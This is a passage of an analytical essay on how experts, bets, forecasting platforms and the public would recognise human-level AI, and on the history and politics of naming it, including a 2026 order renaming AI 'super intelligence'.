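Agreement = P(arrival) × recognition rate + P(no arrival) × false-recognition rate

Suppose a panellist called Ines gives an 80 per cent chance of agreement and thinks the false-recognition rate is 5 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives her implied probability of arrival as (0.80 − 0.05) divided by (recognition rate − 0.05). If she thinks the recognition rate is 95 per cent, this is 0.75 / 0.90, or 83 per cent. If she thinks it is 85 per cent, this is 0.75 / 0.80, or 94 per cent.

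| Recognition rate | Chance of arrival if false recognition is 5% | Chance of arrival if false recognition is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 77% |
| 90% | 88% | 83% |
| 85% | 94% | 91% |

If Ines expects the panel to miss more real cases of AGI but still thinks agreement is 80 per cent likely, she must be more confident that AGI will arrive. With a recognition rate of 80 per cent and false recognition at 5 per cent, she would have to be certain of it. A panellist who believes the AI effect is strong should therefore put the chance of agreement well below 80 per cent, unless she is nearly sure that AGI will arrive or thinks false recognition is likely too.

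These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how well such a panel recognises AGI. Five per cent might be too low for false recognition. If the panel voted every year and one mistaken majority was enough, a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistake each year would add up to about 31 per cent over the seventy-four years from 2027 to 2100. The table shows that someone who gives 80 per cent for agreement could reasonably give anything from the high seventies to the mid-nineties for arrival. It doesn't show what the experts think about arrival, because the 80 per cent is the panel's median and not any one person's belief.

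The year also needs correcting. If Ines expects the panel to take five years to agree, a median of 2050 for agreement becomes 2045 for arrival. The panel might not reach a majority by 2100 on a machine that arrived in 2097, which is another reason for a recognition rate below 100 per cent.

The same formula helps with the forecasts about Bostrom. A superforecaster who held both of the group's median beliefs would give AGI at most a 13 per cent chance by 2050, because that was the figure for 2070. To put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI at 21 per cent, she would have to think he had at least a 9 per cent chance of affirming it if it did not exist, even if she were sure he would recognise it when it did. For an expert who held both of the experts' medians, that chance of error would be at least 27 per cent. Those error rates are high for a philosopher who has studied the subject for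 decades, so a difference in definition is the more likely explanation.

### Written conditions and bets

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus avoid most of this by writing down conditions in advance. The platform still has to decide whether a system has met them, but its staff have little to gain from either answer. Passing an exam is one of the conditions, so they can't discount it in 2032 by deciding that it never required intelligence. However, a question can stay open even when a machine is easily good enough, as with the old Atari game, because nobody has run the test.

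Platforms can also find out which forecasters to trust on nearer questions, although past success elsewhere is not a safe guide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark results. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. The superforecasters he had recruited through another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most, and still did a year later. People who underestimate future progress may still recognise it promptly when it happens, but anyone choosing a panel should probably include some who weren't surprised.

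A bet gives one side a reason to dispute a claim of success. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. Their test is much harder than the ones GPT-4.5 has passed. Three judges each interview the machine for two hours and each of three people for two hours. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and also do well when the judges rank all four contestants by how human they seem.

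Kapor and Kurzweil's bet is still open. Jones and Bergen's results don't settle it, because their longest games lasted fifteen minutes, while each judge in the bet would spend two hours with the machine. But three judges are very few. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, participants judged real humans to be human only 67 per cent of the time. If the bet's judges did no better, an ordinary person would fail to convince two of the three that they were human about a quarter of the time.

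Gary Marcus has a bet that ends sooner with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Four of them come from the five that Marcus offered Musk in 2022, leaving out the kitchen task. Three more are to write accurate short biographies, write legal briefs without inventing cases, and learn almost any new video game within hours. The last three are to produce Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries, with little or no human help. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, he can expect to make money for charity only if he has at least a 91 per cent chance of winning.

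According to the AGI Society, the two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus pointed to the list when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. This bet is also still open and has about a year left. Because AI can fail only two tasks, it must succeed in at least one of the three that require prize-winning quality. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate for a Nobel-level discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. But Alpöge steered the research, so Marcus could say that it had too much human help. Marcus and Brundage agreed to let judges decide such things, so their bet also depends partly on a panel, although the judges would answer a much narrower question than whether AGI exists.

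### What the public thinks

Ordinary people have no vote on any of these panels, but they decide how words are used. In a January 2025 Elon University survey of American adults who used language models, 49 per cent thought the models were smarter than they were themselves. This comes close to the change in usage that Turing predicted.

Users in the Elon survey who called the models "smarter" could easily have meant that the models know more facts, as people have long accepted that encyclopedias do. The result therefore doesn't show that half of these users believe in human-level AI. In Stone's study from the same year, participants rated ChatGPT below human adults at thinking. Both results can be right if people consider the models very knowledgeable but not very thoughtful. The Elon survey also left out people who had never used a language model, and they may well be less impressed.

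Asking the public whether AGI exists is harder, because many people don't know the term, and a pollster who explains it has to choose one of the competing definitions. Even among the researchers in the Cybernews survey, only about 22 per cent said it already existed. A higher figure in a public poll might only mean that the pollster had chosen a definition that was easier to meet.

The public may also be behind on what machines can do. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the public's median forecast for AI's 80 per cent time horizon at the end of the year was three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Claude Mythos Preview had passed that by May. The public didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2037, seven years later than the experts did. Few people outside software follow such measurements, but the gap suggests that the public could take years to recognise human-level AI after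 it arrives.

The public is also prone to both the ELIZA effect and the AI effect, so a majority could be wrong in either direction about whether a machine is intelligent. But the majority can't really be wrong about what people will call the machine.

### Which procedures to trust

A procedure that helps prevent a premature declaration may be bad at resisting the AI effect. Judges who avoid accepting a machine too early by demanding more evidence after every success may never accept one.

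| Who decides | Resists the AI effect? | Resists premature declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, since it wants the credit | No |
| An expert panel that a contract sets up, with money on both sides | Only partly, since one side gains by denial | Yes |
| One named person | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |
| A majority of an expert panel | Partly, if it keeps to a written definition | Mostly |
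| A platform with written conditions | Yes | Only if the conditions are hard to meet by narrow means |
| A bet with tasks and judges | Yes | Yes, if the tasks are varied enough |
| The public | No | No |

Bets and written conditions resist the AI effect best because people set the standard before they know how a machine will meet it. The best protection against a premature claim is an opponent, which the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement had and the claims of September 2026 lacked. A well-designed bet has both a standard set in advance and an opponent. But Kapor and Kurzweil's bet covers only conversation, and Marcus and Brundage's covers almost nothing physical, so winning either wouldn't show that high-level machine intelligence had arrived.

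It would help to record separately when a machine passes a test for AGI and when people agree that AGI exists. An organisation with no financial interest in the result could publish a broad set of tasks now, invite sceptics to criticise them, and note the year a machine first passes. It could also ask a similarly chosen panel each year whether AGI exists. If a machine passed in 2041 and the panel first agreed in 2049, people could still dispute the choice of tasks, but they would know that recognition came eight years after the test was passed.

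## What the machines have been called, and what they may be called

People could accept a machine as intelligent without calling it artificial intelligence, or keep using that name for machines that nobody considers intelligent. Researchers, companies and governments have renamed these machines several times, often for reasons that had little to do with the machines' intelligence.

### Why McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence"

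John McCarthy chose the bold name "artificial intelligence" partly because a cautious title had disappointed him. Before the Dartmouth project, he and Claude Shannon had put together a book of papers. McCarthy wanted a title that would attract work on subjects such as language and game playing, but Shannon insisted on *Automata Studies* because he thought the alternatives were too flashy. Most of the papers they received were narrowly mathematical. Artzi quotes Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, in which McCarthy recalls being so unenthusiastic about them that Shannon ended up doing the work.

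"Cybernetics" was an obvious alternative, but it was Norbert Wiener's word for his own study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In a book review quoted in *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024), McCarthy wrote that the field's focus on analogue feedback seemed misguided, and that he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. According to *What’s in a name?* (2024), Wiener was possessive about his ideas and had already clashed with Shannon over their contributions to information theory. McCarthy feared that Wiener would dominate any meeting on cybernetics.

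Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were also at Dartmouth, disliked McCarthy's choice. They preferred "complex information processing", which was accurate but broad enough to include a payroll system. McCarthy later said that the conference had made his phrase dominate the others. The National's *Trump to ban the term AI 'in all relevant documents'* (2026) quotes an obituary that says he came to think "computational intelligence" would have been more apt, "if less alluring".

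In a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan points out that McCarthy emphasised logic, while Wiener's programme was closer to statistics and pattern recognition. Wiener's approach now dominates, so McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" refers largely to the kind of work he wanted to keep at a distance. The name has survived this change of method and will probably survive others.

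### When "AI" became a liability

The name became less useful once funders lost patience with the field. Bender dates the first big cuts to official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973, which contrasted researchers' enthusiasm with their results. After that, it was safer to name a project after the problem it was meant to solve.

Some of the replacement names became well known. "Expert systems" were programs that applied rules collected from specialists such as doctors, and companies bought many of them in the 1980s. Some people preferred the name "knowledge-based systems", in what the historian Margaret Boden calls the mistaken belief that it raised fewer philosophical problems. When expert systems disappointed their buyers too, "machine learning" had the advantage of implying only that a program would find patterns in data.

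Researchers also had reasons other than disguise for using these names. Machine learning has had its own international conference since 1980, shortly before funding for AI grew. Its researchers evidently wanted a name for their speciality even when they had no particular need to disguise their work.

Artzi follows the historian Stephanie Dick, who argues that machine-learning researchers did not willingly adopt the old name "AI", and that it came back largely through funding programmes and the way other people described the work to the public. The people who build a technology may therefore have little influence over what everyone else calls it.

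Once the label "AI" helped to sell things, some companies used it falsely. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges of making misleading claims about AI. Delphia had told clients that their data made its AI better at predicting which companies would do well. The SEC found that Delphia didn't have the abilities it advertised. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

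When AI funding was scarce, researchers did AI research under other names. The number of products labelled "AI" in a given year is poor evidence of how much AI there is, because it also depends on whether the label attracts money or drives it away.

### "AGI" and "synthetic intelligence"

Many people at Dartmouth had used "artificial intelligence" to mean, roughly, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. By the 1990s the term covered so many narrow programs that anyone who still wanted such a machine needed another name. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. A few years later, Shane Legg independently suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a title for a book about such machines. The book came out in 2007.

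The term AGI has started to fall out of favor too. Sam Altman has dismissed it as a marketing term, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depends on it. Companies had begun moving to a stronger word, "superintelligence," well before the claims of 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

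In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland suggested that "synthetic intelligence" would describe the field's goal better than "artificial intelligence", but the name never caught on. A synthetic diamond is a real diamond that somebody made, while a simulated diamond is a piece of glass or something similar. "Artificial" can describe either a real thing or an imitation, as in "artificial light" and "artificial flowers".

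The name Haugeland proposed is clearer, but it implies that the machine's intelligence is genuine, which people like Searle would never have accepted. Haugeland also proposed it thirty years late, when "AI" was already in the titles of journals and conferences.

### "Super intelligence" by order

US President Donald Trump shares Haugeland's complaint about the word "artificial". At an AI summit in July 2025, he said he couldn't stand the word and proposed "genius" instead, according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. In September 2026, he told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Amar Ujala's *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’* reports that he settled on the name after a poll on X whose other options included "extreme intelligence" and "supreme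 intelligence".

Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September. The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to use the new terms in letters, websites, reports and policy documents and not to "acknowledge" the old ones. The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when the field got its name.

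Another reason Trump's government dropped the term "AI" was that it put off voters. Hindustan Times cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the new label as part of an effort to change the narrative. Researchers in the 1970s had also dropped the term, because it put off funders.

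On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. When the United States and China agreed that month to hold talks, Washington called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Federal agencies have mostly complied. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, report that the department extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles but kept the old words in legal language and historical records. On 13 November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) notes that the office's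 programmes continue unchanged. A month after the order, however, Amar Ujala found that officials and researchers were still saying "AI" in meetings and then correcting themselves.

Few outside government have adopted the new name. Musk has, and so has Meta, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). But most technology companies, media outlets and governments outside the United States still say "AI", according to The National. The International Monetary Fund declined a White House request to switch, and Newsbeast's *«Θα απαγορεύσουμε επίσημα τον όρο “Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη”»* reports that "artificial intelligence" remains the standard term in the Associated Press's style guide.

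Even Trump's party has been slow to switch. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cites a count by The Washington Post in which only about one in twelve online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new name. In several hours of panel discussions at the Federal Reserve, speakers said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times. The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reports that at the end of November, a CNN analyst compared a month of Google searches and found "artificial intelligence" ahead in all fifty states. Adoption has been weak for a name backed by a president, though it has had only two months to spread.

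Trump responded in October by calling people who still say "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", and in late November he said the SEC would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. It would also be odd for the SEC to require a word that most researchers consider an exaggeration, since it punished companies in 2024 for exaggerating their technology.

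The new name, "super intelligence", may not reassure people, because it describes what many of them worry about. The CNN analyst Harry Enten pointed to a September poll in which 88 per cent of Americans said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans.

### What a new name does to the evidence

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. It now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, with a note giving the former name. IBTimes UK reports the latest answers.

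| Does the business use it in any function? | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

Almost all of the rise in "do not know" corresponds to a fall in "no", which is roughly what confusion about the name would produce. Firms that don't use chatbots or anything similar may be unsure whether they already have "Super Intelligence", whereas those that use a chatbot every day can probably guess what the question means.

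However, nobody has shown that the new wording caused the change, and the published files don't show when it began. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that each business answers only once every twelve weeks, so consecutive surveys cover different firms. The bureau had also broadened its question in November 2025, from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function. Anyone tracking AI adoption through these years now has to allow for two changes of wording.

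The new name causes a worse problem for claims about human-level AI, because "superintelligence" already meant a hypothetical machine that outdoes everyone. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* asks how readers should interpret a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which could be about today's chatbots or such a machine.

Under Trump's order, the term covers whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition arguably includes a program that recommends films.

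In the government's sense of the word, superintelligence had existed for years when Musk announced its arrival in November 2026. His dispute with LeCun makes sense only if both meant the older, much stronger idea. The accord uses the name in a third sense, since its commitments are for companies with frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. A forecast such as "the US government will report using superintelligence by 2030" would have come true within weeks of the order, even if the machines had not improved.

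### How law fixes a name

The president's order can change the words agencies use, but only Congress can replace the legal definition of "artificial intelligence." The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. For now, "Super Intelligence" takes its meaning from the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence," a term that officials may not "acknowledge."

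The order also gave Trump's science adviser sixty days to draft a new legal definition, though it doesn't require anyone to publish the draft. If Congress adopted a new definition, a narrower one could remove some companies' products from the scope of AI laws, while a broader one could bring in software that people hadn't thought of as AI. Companies would have good reason to lobby over the wording, even if they didn't care about the name.

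The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The word "infer" is meant to exclude ordinary software that only follows rules its programmers wrote.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition. They exclude some long-established methods, including basic data processing and certain classical heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding good answers quickly. One example is a chess program that looks ahead through the moves, assumes that each player will choose the best one (a method called minimax), and scores the resulting positions by a formula.

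Deep Blue worked largely in this way, so the machine that beat Kasparov might not count as AI in Europe. An early expert system for medical diagnosis probably would, because the guidelines include programs that reason from encoded knowledge. A legal definition that excludes Deep Blue would resemble the AI effect, but pride is an unlikely reason for it. Legislators wanted to regulate systems that might harm people in ways their makers can't easily foresee, and chess programs are not a major concern. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

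Legal definitions slow down changes of name. Once contracts, regulations and court decisions refer to "artificial intelligence", lawyers will go on using the phrase even if everyone else stops. But lawyers and officials are a small share of the people who talk about these machines, and a legal term can easily differ from the ordinary one.

### Candidates for 2100

Most of the new names that lasted drew a distinction people needed. "Machine learning" distinguished programs that learn from those that follow written rules, and "AGI" distinguished the ambition to match people from the narrow programs of the 1990s. "Super intelligence", as Trump uses it, removes a distinction, because it covers both film recommenders and machines cleverer than any human. This is the best reason to doubt that it will replace "AI". The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports that Simon Coghlan, who lectures on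 digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, also doubts that the name will stick, because it exaggerates what the technology can do now. That objection would weaken if the machines improved enough.

The table gives rough chances for what most English speakers will usually call machines that can do nearly all the mental work people do, if such machines exist by 2100. The chances are judgements, because no survey or model has estimated them.

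| Usual name in 2100 | Nearest precedent | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | The same name since 1955, through several changes of method | 55% |
| Names of products or of particular jobs | "Spam filter", "satnav" | 15% |
| A name that hardly anyone uses yet | "Artificial intelligence" itself, in 1954 | 15% |
| A stronger name, such as "superintelligence" | "Supercomputer", which never replaced "computer" | 10% |
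| No special name | "Computer", which once meant a person who did sums | 5% |

The name "artificial intelligence" has the strongest precedent. It has survived two slumps in funding and the objections of people who were at Dartmouth and, so far, of an American president. But 2100 is seventy-four years away, which is long enough for a name to fall out of use. Newspapers in the early 1950s often called computers "electronic brains", and almost nobody does now. There is a fair chance that the machines will be given a name nobody has thought of yet.

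Product and field names will certainly also be used, since people already say they asked Claude or ChatGPT. They are less likely to become the usual term for the whole group, because lawmakers, journalists and anyone comparing products need a word that covers them all. They would be more likely to if the machines turned out to be specialised, as LeCun expects, and people rarely had reason to talk about them together.

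People could easily keep a stronger name for the most capable machines. "Supercomputer" has been in use for decades, but it refers to whichever computers are the fastest at the time. A modern phone is far faster than the supercomputers of the 1970s, but nobody calls it a supercomputer. Similarly, if every office had a machine that outperformed its staff, people would probably reserve "superintelligence" for even more intelligent machines.

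The machines would be most fully accepted if they had no special name. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and the word then passed to the machines that took over the work. Similarly, people in 2100 might say they had asked a lawyer, and mention that the lawyer was a machine only if someone asked. They might then need a new term for human lawyers, as guitarists began to say "acoustic guitar" once there were electric ones. Dropping the special name seems unlikely to become the general habit, because people will often want to know whether they are dealing with a person, and some laws already require companies to tell them.

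If the name "AI" survives, that won't show that people accept the machines as intelligent. People in 2100 could say it without thinking of the word "intelligence", just as hardly anyone who says "radar" now thinks of "radio detection and ranging", the phrase it abbreviates. The verbs people use would be better evidence of what they believe, as Turing saw when he predicted how they would speak of machines thinking. A researcher could ask people who say that a machine "understood" a question whether they mean it literally, and see whether they still say so.
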